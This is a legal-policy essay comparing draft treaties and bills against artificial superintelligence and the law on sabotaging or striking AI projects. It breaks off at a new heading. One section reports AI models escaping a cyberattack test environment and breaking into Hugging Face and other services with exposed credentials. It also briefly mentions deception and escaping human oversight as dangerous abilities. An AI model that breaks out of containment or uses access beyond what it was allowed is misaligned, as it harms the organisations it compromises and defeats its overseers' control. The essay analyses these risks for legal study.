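Existing law gives courts no clear rule against building AI that humans cannot control, so campaigners and legislators have drafted four texts of their own, none of which is in force. Two are draft treaties that would bind governments. The first, from 2023, would cap computing power globally, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, published the second in November 2025. The remaining two are bills that legislators in Washington and London brought forward in September 2026, under which people could go to prison.

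The texts differ most clearly when applied to a single case. Suppose a laboratory in a country that has joined no AI agreement trains a general-purpose model for office work. The training run uses 3 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations developers count to measure a run's size. A thousand of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips would take about three months to do this if each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Nobody is hurt, and the director sincerely believes the model is harmless.

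### The 2023 treaty: a cap on computing power

Miotti (2023), then at the AI company Conjecture, drafted a "Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence" in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Each member would prohibit developing, deploying, transferring, possessing or using AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, whether for civilian or military purposes. Developers of systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show that they were following safeguards such as outside audits and risk assessments. A separate clause would prohibit human-level AI and ASI of any size. The treaty defines ASI as AI that exceeds human performance in most or all domains.

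Miotti expected these limits to go out of date, because better algorithms let developers build equally capable systems with less computing power. The members would therefore meet at least once a year to review them. An international agency could also lift the cap if it had compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely.

All these duties fall on governments. The treaty creates no crime for engineers or companies and sets no mental element or penalty. Members need only take "appropriate measures" to enforce it. This gap is surprising because Miotti lists the Chemical Weapons Convention among his models, and that convention requires members to pass criminal laws against private offenders and apply them to their own nationals abroad. Without a similar clause, one member could punish an illegal training run with prison and another with a small fine.

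The hypothetical laboratory has trained its model at three times the cap, but its government never joined the treaty, so the cap does not apply. The treaty would have members report suspected dangerous projects to the UN Security Council, so they could report the laboratory. The treaty would give them no power to put the director on trial.

### The MIRI agreement: a presumption about large training runs

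*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. It describes ASI as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks", a higher threshold than Miotti's. Members would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would not need approval.

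The coalition would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the rate assumed for the invented laboratory, they would take about 18 days to reach the lower limit and nearly five years to reach the upper one. Someone could therefore break the monitoring rule fairly easily with a small hidden cluster, but a prohibited run on it would be very slow.

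Nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities, so Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit, which some existing models already exceed. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and that training gpt-oss-120B, an American one, took about 5 × 10²⁴. The agreement would let people keep using existing AI but stop new training on that scale.

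A ban on building ASI is hard to enforce before ASI exists, because developers can always say they were aiming at something less. The MIRI agreement therefore includes a presumption that unauthorised training over the limits is meant to create ASI. That presumption would cover the invented laboratory's training run, even though DeepSeek used more computing power to train a model that anyone can download.

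The presumption makes more sense as a rule for inspectors than as a description of what the director wanted, which it would get wrong. Inspectors can count chips and measure electricity, but they can't see motives. If a government had to prove another's intentions before it could object, the other might finish a secret project first.

The presumption would apply between governments, not in criminal trials. Scher and colleagues would prohibit dangerous research by law and use national law-enforcement agencies to help find chips. A treaty alone does not normally subject individuals to trial, so a researcher would face prison only under a member country's own law. American and Chinese legislators would have to define the mental element and set the sentence, and might do so differently. If legislators carried the presumption into criminal law, judges in many countries would have to consider whether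 it was compatible with the presumption of innocence.

The invented laboratory's director would not face such a trial at home, because her government has not joined any such agreement. The coalition would pressure that government with export controls and sanctions. As a last resort, it could take Protective Actions, MIRI's term for measures, including force, to stop ASI development.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

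Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced their bill on 3 September 2026. The announcement, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, called the legislation "forthcoming". The sponsors' release of 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, says they introduced it that day, although MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) gives the date as 3 September. The bill still had no number, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

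The definition of ASI changed in those three weeks. Sanders and Casar's first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system with abilities that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to have them. The later version, quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, covers an AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". The first wording might have covered chatbots already on sale, since many match an ordinary person at translation, programming and much else. Both versions also cover any AI capable of disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

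The ban on ASI would be permanent. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public. Roll Call reports that the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions.

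Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, a maximum the sponsors compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that this maximum would apply "in some cases". Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a legal action that, according to MeriTalk, dissolves the company, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. The penalties would also apply to attempts to get round the pauses and prohibitions.

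The sponsors' summaries specify neither a mental element nor a territorial limit. If the statute also left them out, American courts would apply two presumptions. They usually read a serious criminal statute as requiring that the accused knew the facts that made the conduct criminal. They also presume that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise, as it did in the federal ban on making atomic weapons, which covers people inside or outside the country.

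This definition depends on ability, so the number of FLOP used to train the invented laboratory's model would not decide whether it was ASI. A model trained with less compute than DeepSeek-R1 would probably not outperform humans in most domains. But it might well deceive a tester, and deception is one of the precursor characteristics. Even so, the bill would most likely not cover a foreign director with no staff or equipment in the United States. Sanders and Casar rely on international agreements, cooperation with allies and export controls to prevent ASI abroad.

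### The UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

The British bill has the most detailed criminal provisions of the four texts. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it on 8 September 2026 as a private member's bill. Such bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. MPs would still have to debate and vote on the bill's principles at second reading before examining its details.

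The campaign group ControlAI wrote the text with support from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a version from May 2026, defines ASI as an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert or render ineffective the relevant human authorities, which are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. Pinsent Masons quotes an almost identical definition from the bill as introduced.

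The definition does not mention human intelligence. A program that could only break into police and military networks might meet it, while a system that outperformed every living mathematician but threatened no one would not.

Under section 7 of the May draft, a person commits an offence by intentionally engaging in activities designed to develop ASI or to make its development easier. A person also commits an offence by acting with reckless disregard to the risk of doing either. Making development easier includes work meant to produce a material improvement in a "precursor skill". The draft names four of these skills:

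- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into harmful acts
- acquiring money and other financial resources
- developing weapons and other high-risk technology

It also includes work to automate AI research. Someone charged with the intentional offence could not plead that she hoped to benefit people, that she followed a voluntary safety code or that the work was a by-product of other research.

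Reckless disregard under Section 8 requires a substantial risk that the person's activities could develop ASI or make its development easier. The person must also have failed to give that risk due consideration, or gone ahead despite it, when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have. A court would presume the substantial risk if the activities led to a material improvement in a precursor skill or were "materially connected with" one. An improvement is material if an expert would consider it a meaningful increase in the system's ability.

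Under this test, a developer could be reckless without noticing the danger. The House of Lords abandoned a similar rule for criminal damage in 2003, when it quashed the convictions of two boys, aged 11 and 12, who had set fire to newspapers behind a shop and caused about £1 million of damage. It held that the prosecution had to prove the boys were aware of the risk. ControlAI's test is less harsh than the old rule, which judged children by what an adult would have noticed. An AI expert who chose not to look for danger would still be liable under ControlAI's test, which reduces the incentive to avoid testing.

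Section 17 sets a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and could face further daily fines if the offence continued. After a conviction, the court would have to order the relevant models, data and hardware to be forfeited and, normally, destroyed. When sentencing, it would consider the offender's seniority, any steps taken to reduce the risk and any cooperation with the authorities.

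Section 38 of the draft applies the offences only to activities in the United Kingdom, meaning that a substantial part of the technical, computational, operational or organisational steps must take place there. A director in California could commit the offence by controlling work in London, but nobody could commit it solely through activities wholly abroad. The invented laboratory would therefore be safe from prosecution in Britain unless a substantial part of its work took place there. If a team in London had designed and managed the training run, for example, a court might decide that this test was met even if every chip was overseas. The prosecutor would still have to prove an offence under section 7, because the draft sets no FLOP limit.

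| Text | What it would forbid | Who is bound | Mental element | Maximum penalty | Territorial reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 treaty | AI above 10²⁴ FLOP; human-level AI and ASI at any size | Member states | None, since it creates no crime | None | The members |
| MIRI agreement | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP; research towards ASI | Member states | Presumption that unauthorised training over the limits aims at ASI | A matter for national law | The members, with pressure on others |
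| Sanders–Casar Act | Developing or deploying ASI | People and companies | Not given in the sponsors' summaries | 20 years; dissolution for companies | Not given in the sponsors' summaries |
| UK bill (May draft) | Developing ASI or making its development easier; deploying or operating it | People, companies and the Crown | Intention or reckless disregard for development; intention for deployment and operation | Life; for companies, £18 million or 10 per cent of turnover, plus daily fines | Work done substantially in the UK |

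### None of them claims universal jurisdiction

None of the four texts would let a state try developers who have no link to it. The two treaties impose duties on governments. The American sponsors plan to deal with foreign projects through diplomacy and trade controls, and the British draft expressly excludes work done wholly abroad.

Parliament has given British courts wider powers over other crimes. They can try an official of any nationality for torture committed anywhere in the world, and British nationals who make chemical weapons abroad. Under ControlAI's draft, a British engineer who moved to the hypothetical laboratory's country would not be guilty of building ASI there, although she could be guilty under British law of making nerve gas there.

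ControlAI's draft would also require the Home Secretary to prepare plans for the arrival of ASI "whether within or outside the United Kingdom", including how the armed forces and intelligence services would respond. This duty would not create a power to prosecute anyone abroad or make an attack on a foreign project lawful under the UN Charter.

A domestic crime is easier to defend in law, because each state can apply its own rules to work on its own territory, but it does not cover ASI built abroad, which campaigners fear just as much. ControlAI presents the domestic ban as a first step towards an international agreement, which could borrow the torture convention's prosecute-or-extradite rule. None of the current drafts would expose the director of the invented laboratory to arrest when she travelled to another country. Under such an agreement, a member state could arrest her when she visited,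 provided that its law covered work done abroad by foreigners.

### The July 2026 break-in under the British test

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a combination of its models had escaped from an environment built to test how well they could carry out cyberattacks. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the models compromised the working systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI later found that they had also used exposed credentials on other services (four, according to MeriTalk). Sen. Bernie Sanders's office says that more than 1,000 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) sent each other tens of thousands of messages, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

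Ordinary hacking law fits this kind of accident poorly. The basic offence under Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires that a person intend to gain access to a computer and know that the access is unauthorised. An engineer who believes that a test is sealed off from the internet does not intend to gain such access.

ControlAI's bill could not apply to the incident, because Parliament had not passed it and there is no sign that a substantial part of the work took place in Britain. But suppose the same thing happened at a London laboratory after the bill became law and ministers made the necessary regulations.

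The prosecutor would need to prove a substantial risk of developing ASI or making its development easier. The danger that a model will break out of a test and attack another company is a different risk, and the draft has no offence of letting a model escape. However, the break-in would be good evidence of the model's abilities. The first precursor skill defined in the draft is the ability to gain unauthorised access to computer systems independently, which these models had done. If an expert found the model meaningfully better at this than its predecessor, the court could presume a substantial risk.

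The laboratory would reply that its test measured the skill but did not improve it. This defence might succeed if the charge concerned the test alone. But the presumption also covers activities that are "materially connected with" an improvement, and a prosecutor could instead charge the laboratory over the training that gave the model its skill.

The prosecutor would then have to show that a reasonable developer with the same expertise would have given the risk more thought or stopped. Section 8 gives little weight to the quality of the containment. A court must consider extra precautions only so far as they were meant to prevent the development of ASI, not to manage the resulting risks. A sealed test environment mostly manages those risks. Removing hacking material from the training data would help the defence more, because it could stop the model from learning to hack.

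A conviction for the test alone therefore looks unlikely. The laboratory would be at greater risk of conviction if it had deliberately trained the model to be better at breaking into systems, because it could then be guilty of the intentional offence even if the model had never escaped. Section 8 also directs the court to consider any failure to act on warnings or test results, so a laboratory that began training a stronger model immediately after the break-in would be much easier to convict than one that stopped to investigate.

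Mondaq also describes an accident in which Anthropic's models reached the internet and compromised three organisations after a misunderstanding between the company and its evaluation partner. Careless network settings would make little difference under the draft, because they have nothing to do with whether the models are becoming more like ASI. This fits the bill's purpose, but a government that wanted to punish careless testing would need a separate offence.

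### Objections from legal certainty

Like the ecocide definition, these drafts face the objection that people could not tell in advance what was forbidden. The European Court of Human Rights accepts some uncertainty in a law if a person with legal advice can foresee the consequences of their actions. American courts can strike down a criminal statute that gives ordinary people no fair notice or invites arbitrary enforcement.

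Definitions based on ability are open to this objection. Nobody has a reliable test for whether a system could disempower humanity, and developers can only estimate a model's abilities before they train it. ControlAI has also proposed a different definition in its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, which Sobel supported. The amendment describes systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". A system that could paralyse the British police without disturbing any other country might be ASI under the bill but not under the amendment.

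A FLOP limit is much clearer because engineers can calculate the size of a training run before they start it, but size is a poor guide to danger. The two treaties would prohibit the invented laboratory's office model, while a smaller model with better algorithms could be more capable yet fall below the limit. A fairer law would probably make it an offence to exceed a fixed limit without a licence and reserve the heaviest penalties for people who knowingly pursued dangerous abilities.

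ControlAI would reduce the uncertainty by letting ministers make regulations that set tests and thresholds as evidence of a material improvement. The timing is a weakness, because the offences would take effect three months after the bill became law, but the draft sets no deadline for the regulations that specify the precursor skills and the precautions. Until ministers made those regulations, developers would have only the broad definition of ASI to go by. Section 20 of the May draft also mistakenly attaches the fine for ignoring the precautions to subsection 13(7), which covers the minister's duty to review them, instead of subsection 13(9), which contains the offence.

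The objection to presumed guilt is strong against some parts of the draft and weak against others. European human rights law allows presumptions within reasonable limits. In 2004 the House of Lords upheld a rule that a drunk person in charge of a car must prove there was no likelihood of their driving it. But in a 2001 drugs case, where the maximum sentence was life, most of the judges preferred to read a similar defence as requiring the accused only to raise some evidence of it, after which the prosecution had to disprove it. A court would have good reason to treat an AI offence with a life sentence the same way.

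Section 8's presumption covers only the existence of a risk, so the prosecutor must still prove that the person responded unreasonably. The next subsection, on breaches of the official precautions, applies only "in the absence of evidence to the contrary", but the presumption of risk lacks that phrase. A judge might conclude that the accused could not challenge the presumption, even with good scientific evidence. Adding the phrase to the presumption of risk would fix this.

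Adding a phrase would not fix section 22. It treats anyone who takes part in activities that contribute to another person's offence as having committed the offence too. The accused escapes liability only if she shows that she did not intend to take part in such activities, could not reasonably have known that she was doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. A safety researcher at a reckless laboratory may know that her work could contribute to ASI, and she would then have no defence, however hard she tried to make the model safer. The law could therefore drive careful people out of the laboratories where they are most needed. The draft would give immunity to whistle-blowers who act in good faith and take reasonable steps to prevent breaches, but that would not help a researcher who stayed and tried to fix the problem from inside.

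Retroactive punishment is a lesser worry. The British offences would apply only after the bill took effect, and the US Constitution forbids Congress to pass retroactive criminal laws. A model trained lawfully before a ban is a harder case. Miotti would prohibit the possession and use of any system trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about twenty times that. Punishing a company for using such a model after the ban would not be retroactive, but the company could fairly ask for compensation and time to comply. The MIRI agreement avoids most of this problem because it allows people to keep using existing models.

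The law already punishes some dangerous conduct, such as drunk driving, even when it harms no one. Under Britain's Explosive Substances Act of 1883, someone who makes an explosive in suspicious circumstances can face life imprisonment even if it never goes off, unless they show a lawful purpose. The danger of ASI would be harder to prove, because experts could offer only disputed forecasts, whereas a chemist can show a jury that a substance explodes.

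That uncertainty makes a life sentence for recklessness hard to justify. An employer whose unsafe work endangers the public without hurting anyone faces at most two years in prison under Britain's main health and safety law. ControlAI can reply that no ordinary workplace threatens the whole population, and that life is only the maximum. But the scale of penalties in its May draft is odd. The Home Secretary could order a laboratory to stop work in an emergency, and a director who defied that order would have ignored a warning about a specific system. The director would still face at most two years, unless prosecutors could also prove one of the main offences.

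## Sabotage and strikes against an AI project: necessity and proportionality

The MIRI agreement would let governments destroy a foreign developer's machines, though none of the four draft laws would put the developer on trial. Two earlier proposals raised the same possibility without relying on a treaty. Existing law gives these ideas little support. A state can perhaps lawfully slow a foreign AI project through sabotage that doesn't amount to force, but bombing one is subject to the UN Charter's limits on force.

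### From a call for airstrikes to a theory of deterrence

In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. If a country that had not agreed to the halt was building a cluster of chips, he wrote, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to stop such runs. When critics accused him of proposing nuclear strikes, he answered that he had meant conventional weapons. He based his argument on the size of the danger and gave no legal basis for bombing a country that had never promised to stop.

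Yudkowsky was recommending a policy, whereas Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predicted in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) that states would sabotage, or threaten to sabotage, any rival project that sought dominance through ASI. Those states would fear that the developer might lose control of its system and endanger everyone, or keep control and have every other state at its mercy. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the AI powers. The sabotage could range from covert operations that degrade a training run to physical attacks on data centres.

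Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of wrecking a project before it succeeds. Rivals must therefore be able to see the project and damage it, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats both abilities as conditions for a stable standoff. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend making data centres more transparent, building them far from cities and telling rivals in advance how a confrontation would escalate.

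*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, breaks the argument for deterrence into three steps: China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops ASI, it acts to prevent that, and Washington backs down rather than risk a world war. The argument fails if any step is wrong. For example, Chinese leaders might not believe that ASI is possible, their sabotage might not work, or an American president might think they were bluffing.

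Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer deterrence to a race, but in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) they warn that if AI projects become too well protected for covert sabotage, only the threat of missile attack will remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would replace threats of preventive war with mutual restraint and resilience. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that the tension comes from building ASI and would exist without MAIM. That may explain why a government would want to attack, but it does not establish a right to do so.

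### Article XII, clause by clause

The MIRI agreement would explicitly permit the threatened action. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar treaties often leave such threats unstated. They put theirs in writing because the agreement depends on deterrence, which they think works better when everyone knows the consequences, and because a written clause can include limits on abuse.

In paragraph 1 the parties recognise that ASI development anywhere threatens them all. They also cite the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter and declare that self-defence may require pre-emptive action.

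Paragraph 2 sets the conditions for a Protective Action. There must be "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is working to develop or deploy ASI in breach of the agreement's rules, or imminently intends to. The target can be outside the agreement, which is odd, because a country cannot breach rules it never accepted. The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, the parties should first try measures such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council.

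A single party may decide that these conditions hold. The Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, can recommend a Protective Action, but paragraph 2 does not require parties to wait for its recommendation. Scher and colleagues hope that parties will wait, and they set short deadlines for that reason. A government accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself.

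Under paragraph 3, the measures can include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military attacks on AI hardware or its supporting facilities. Paragraph 4 requires parties to minimise harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". Paragraph 5 forbids them to use a Protective Action as a pretext for taking territory or resources, changing a regime or pursuing wider military aims.

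Under paragraph 6, the acting state must publish a statement of the action's purpose, its targets and the conditions for ending it, either at the start or as soon as security permits. Paragraph 7 requires the state to stop when the coalition certifies that the work has ended, when inspectors verify that the chips have been surrendered or destroyed, or when the state decides that the threat is over. In paragraph 8, the other parties promise neither to retaliate against an action that follows these rules nor to call it aggression.

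Finally, paragraph 9 requires the Executive Council to review every action. If the Council finds an action unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can restrict the offender's own AI work, take its hardware, call for sanctions or recommend a Protective Action against the offender. These remedies come from the article on disputes, and none of them compensates the people who were bombed. If the Council had to reach this finding by consensus, as it must to order a surprise inspection, a member that had carried out the attack could block the finding.

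A country could not escape Protective Actions by leaving the agreement, because Article XV keeps former members exposed to them. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the UN sanctions on North Korea after it had withdrawn from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the Security Council imposed those sanctions, using powers that a coalition of states does not have. Scher and colleagues also cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the strikes on Iran in June 2025, and Stuxnet, a program that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2010 and was reportedly an American and Israeli operation. These cases show that governments attack programmes they fear, but no government has publicly defended Stuxnet as lawful, and the legality of both bombing campaigns is still disputed.

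Article XII could apply even to the hypothetical laboratory with its office model, because of the agreement's presumption about large training runs. A member could present the laboratory's training run as credible evidence, impose sanctions and, if the laboratory continued, attack it. The requirements of necessity and proportionality should prevent such an attack, but the attacking state would be the first to judge whether they were met.

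### Sabotage that is not force

In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen ask whether the United States could lawfully corrupt the data on which China trains its AI. They say they are not advocating it. They think such an operation would be unlikely to count as a use of force, so the United States would not need to claim self-defence.

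Sabotage would still have to respect the rule against intervention, which forbids a state to coerce another in matters the other is entitled to decide for itself. Corn and Jensen think that whether an operation breaks this rule depends on its purpose. Slowing a rival's research might not be coercion, but trying to dictate China's actions could be. They conclude that carefully designed sabotage might break no rule of international law, but note that there is little state practice to go on.

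A state acting under MAIM would have difficulty using this defence. MAIM's purpose is to make a government abandon a policy, and the threat deters a rival only if the rival knows that purpose. Quiet sabotage that only delays a project is easier to defend in law but deters less.

Governments also disagree about whether coercion is the right test. France and Germany hold that damaging computers on their territory can violate their sovereignty even if nobody is coerced, whereas Britain has said that no separate rule against violating sovereignty exists for cyber operations. If the French and German view is correct, much of this sabotage would be unlawful unless the state responsible had an excuse, such as a valid countermeasure or a plea of necessity.

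### Countermeasures

A countermeasure must answer a wrong that the target state has already committed, and Corn and Jensen find that China's AI research is usually not such a wrong. It must also aim to make the target comply, not to punish it. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, the responding state should normally call on the target to stop, give notice of what it plans to do and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to protect its rights. As far as possible, it should choose measures with reversible effects, and it must end them when the target complies.

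Suspending a trade agreement or freezing assets fits these rules fairly well. Locking a laboratory out of its computers for a month might also fit. Destroying a trained model would be harder to justify because the damage could be permanent, and the articles rule out bombing altogether. Secret sabotage raises another problem, because a government that thinks its training run failed through bad luck would not know that anyone wants it to stop.

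A universal offence would supply the wrongful act needed to justify countermeasures only if it required governments to prevent unsafe AI development as well as making the work a crime for individuals. Even if governments owed this duty to all states, they would disagree about who may enforce it. Estonia's president said in 2019 that states could take countermeasures to support the victim of a cyber operation, and Ireland later accepted this in limited circumstances. France rejected the idea in 2019, and Canada said in 2022 it saw too little state practice to support it.

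An ASI treaty could avoid this dispute among its own members. Under the 2001 articles, every party counts as injured when a breach radically changes the position of all the others. The Commission gave disarmament treaties as an example, because each party disarms only on condition that the rest do. A ban on ASI would work the same way, so if one member secretly began a prohibited project, the others could claim to be injured themselves.

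### The plea of necessity

Necessity is the defence that an otherwise unlawful act was the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril. The International Law Commission illustrated it with the case of the *Torrey Canyon*, a tanker registered in Liberia that ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, in March 1967 and began to spill oil. When other methods failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no government protested.

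Necessity does not depend on any wrong by the other state, so a government could plead it even against an AI project that broke no rule. But the conditions are very strict. The act must not seriously damage an essential interest of the state it affects or of the international community. The plea also fails if any other lawful method was available, even a more expensive one. While governments can still negotiate, restrict chip exports or impose sanctions, a state that sabotaged an AI project would struggle to show that it had no alternative.

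Imminence is just as difficult to establish. In 1989 Hungary suspended work on a joint dam project with Czechoslovakia, partly because it feared for Budapest's drinking water. The International Court of Justice accepted in 1997 that a country's natural environment could be an essential interest, but found the dangers too uncertain and too distant. It added that a peril far in the future can still be imminent if it is already certain and inevitable. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent. If that is right, the danger is terrible but neither certain nor inevitable.

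A state also cannot plead necessity if it helped to create the danger. The United States and China are best able to sabotage a foreign AI project, but both have encouraged their own companies to build more powerful systems. A small country with no frontier laboratory would have a stronger plea but would probably lack the means to carry out the sabotage.

Necessity also cannot excuse a breach of a peremptory norm, such as the prohibition of aggression. Some lawyers argue that a limited strike might fall short of aggression and so remain excusable, and Belgium relied partly on necessity to defend the bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999. But the UN Charter has its own exceptions to the ban on force, and necessity is not one of them.

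If unsafe AI development became a universal offence, the target's government could hardly call such development an essential interest. But the offence's new status would not make the danger more imminent or remove the alternatives to sabotage. Even after a successful plea of necessity, the saboteur might still owe compensation.

### Self-defence before there is an attack

Article XII relies on self-defence, which requires an armed attack or, on the broader view, an imminent one. Corn and Jensen consider it extremely unlikely that China's development of AI would count as an imminent armed attack on the United States. Developing a dangerous technology is not an attack, and although AI Frontiers suggests that building superintelligence "could be considered an act of war", the Charter does not use that term.

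The accident that most worries campaigners, a laboratory losing control of its AI system, fits the self-defence rule especially badly. In a 2003 case between Iran and the United States, the International Court of Justice looked for evidence that Iran had laid mines with the specific intention of harming American ships. Some lawyers criticised that requirement, but if the Court applied it to AI, the laboratory would not have attacked anyone, however many people its system later killed. A self-defence claim would be stronger against a government building ASI to disarm its rivals, though it would still depend on stretching "imminent" to cover the last chance to act.

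Even announcing a readiness to strike can be unlawful. The Charter bans both the use and the threat of force, and the Court said in 1996 that a state may not declare itself ready to use force if that use would be unlawful. A government that adopted Yudkowsky's policy, or warned a rival that it would bomb a data centre under MAIM, could therefore violate the Charter even if it never attacked.

The MIRI agreement could not remove this obstacle, because the Charter prevails over a member's other agreements. Parties to the agreement might instead consent to Protective Actions on their own soil. The African Union's founding treaty has a similar provision, which gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state over war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity, if its assembly decides to. Lawyers would argue about whether a government could withdraw its consent shortly before a strike.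 The members' consent would also not cover a country outside the agreement, which is the kind of country Yudkowsky had in mind.

In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that parties might explore extending crimes against humanity to a researcher who deliberately seeks ASI "at the expense of the people of Earth". Labelling her work a universal offence would expose her to trial, but it would not make that work an armed attack. The label might make the Security Council more willing to authorise force.

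### Three tests of proportionality

Article XII requires Protective Actions to be proportionate but does not specify what they must be proportionate to. International law has three separate tests of proportionality, and each compares the harm the response causes with something different.

| Response | What the law weighs it against | Example that would probably fail |
|---|---|---|
| Countermeasure | The injury from the original breach, including its gravity and the rights at stake | Shutting down a country's banks over one unlicensed training run |
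| Self-defence | The force needed to stop or repel the attack | Bombing every data centre in a country when disabling one would end the attack |
| A single attack in war | The concrete and direct military advantage expected from that attack | Killing hundreds of civilians to damage a minor computing site |

In the dam dispute, Czechoslovakia diverted most of the Danube into a canal on its own territory after Hungary abandoned the project. The diversion was an effective response to Hungary's breach, but the International Court of Justice held that it was a disproportionate countermeasure because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a common river. A state that objected to a foreign training run would have to measure its response against an injury that had not yet happened.

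In self-defence, a state may use more force than the attacker did if it needs to. This proportionality test restrains very little when the feared result is extinction, because almost any attack would do less harm. The limits would then have to come from requiring good evidence of the threat and the lack of any other remedy.

The test for attacks in war applies to both sides, whoever started the fighting. A commander may aim only at military objectives, and must call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected advantage. That advantage must be military, and it is not obvious that preventing a civilian company from causing an accident would count. Article XII's instruction to protect civilians "subject to mission requirements" is weaker than this test, since it could let the mission override their protection.

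### An illustrative calculation

People who defend a strike on an ASI project often think in simpler terms, comparing how many people it might kill with how many it might save. None of the legal tests works that way, but working through the comparison shows what its result depends on. The figures here are illustrative, not estimates.

Suppose that a strike carries a 1 per cent risk of a war that kills 1 billion people. The expected death toll is 0.01 × 1 billion, or 10 million. In a world of about 8 billion people, a strike that cuts the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points saves an expected 0.001 × 8 billion, or about 8 million lives, which is not enough to justify it. If it cuts the chance by 1 percentage point, it saves about 80 million, eight times the expected death toll. The expected deaths and lives saved are equal when the reduction is 0.125 percentage points.

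So the strike is right only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than one in 800, or 0.125 percentage points. Estimating the reduction means multiplying three probabilities: that this project would produce ASI, that its ASI would kill everyone, and that the strike would prevent this and not merely delay it. Sensible people could hold estimates that lead to opposite verdicts. If each probability is 10 per cent, the reduction is 0.1 points and the strike is wrong. Raising the second to 20 per cent and the third to 50 per cent makes the reduction 1 point, which would justify the strike.

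No one can measure these quantities, because there are no past cases of ASI to count. Surveys of experts collect opinions about AI in general, so they are little help in estimating the risk from a particular facility. The effect of the strike also depends partly on political reactions. The developer might rebuild underground with less concern for safety, a rival might take the lead, or the attack might end negotiations over a treaty. In any of those cases, the strike could increase the risk of extinction that the calculation assumes it would reduce.

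The 1 per cent risk of war is a guess too, though historians can at least study earlier crises between nuclear powers. If it were 5 per cent, the strike would have to reduce the chance of extinction by 0.625 percentage points for the expected deaths to balance. Counting the people who would never be born if humanity died out would lower that threshold so far that a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction could outweigh any war that left survivors. A government could then justify an attack on the faintest suspicion.

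### Who may be killed to prevent a future harm

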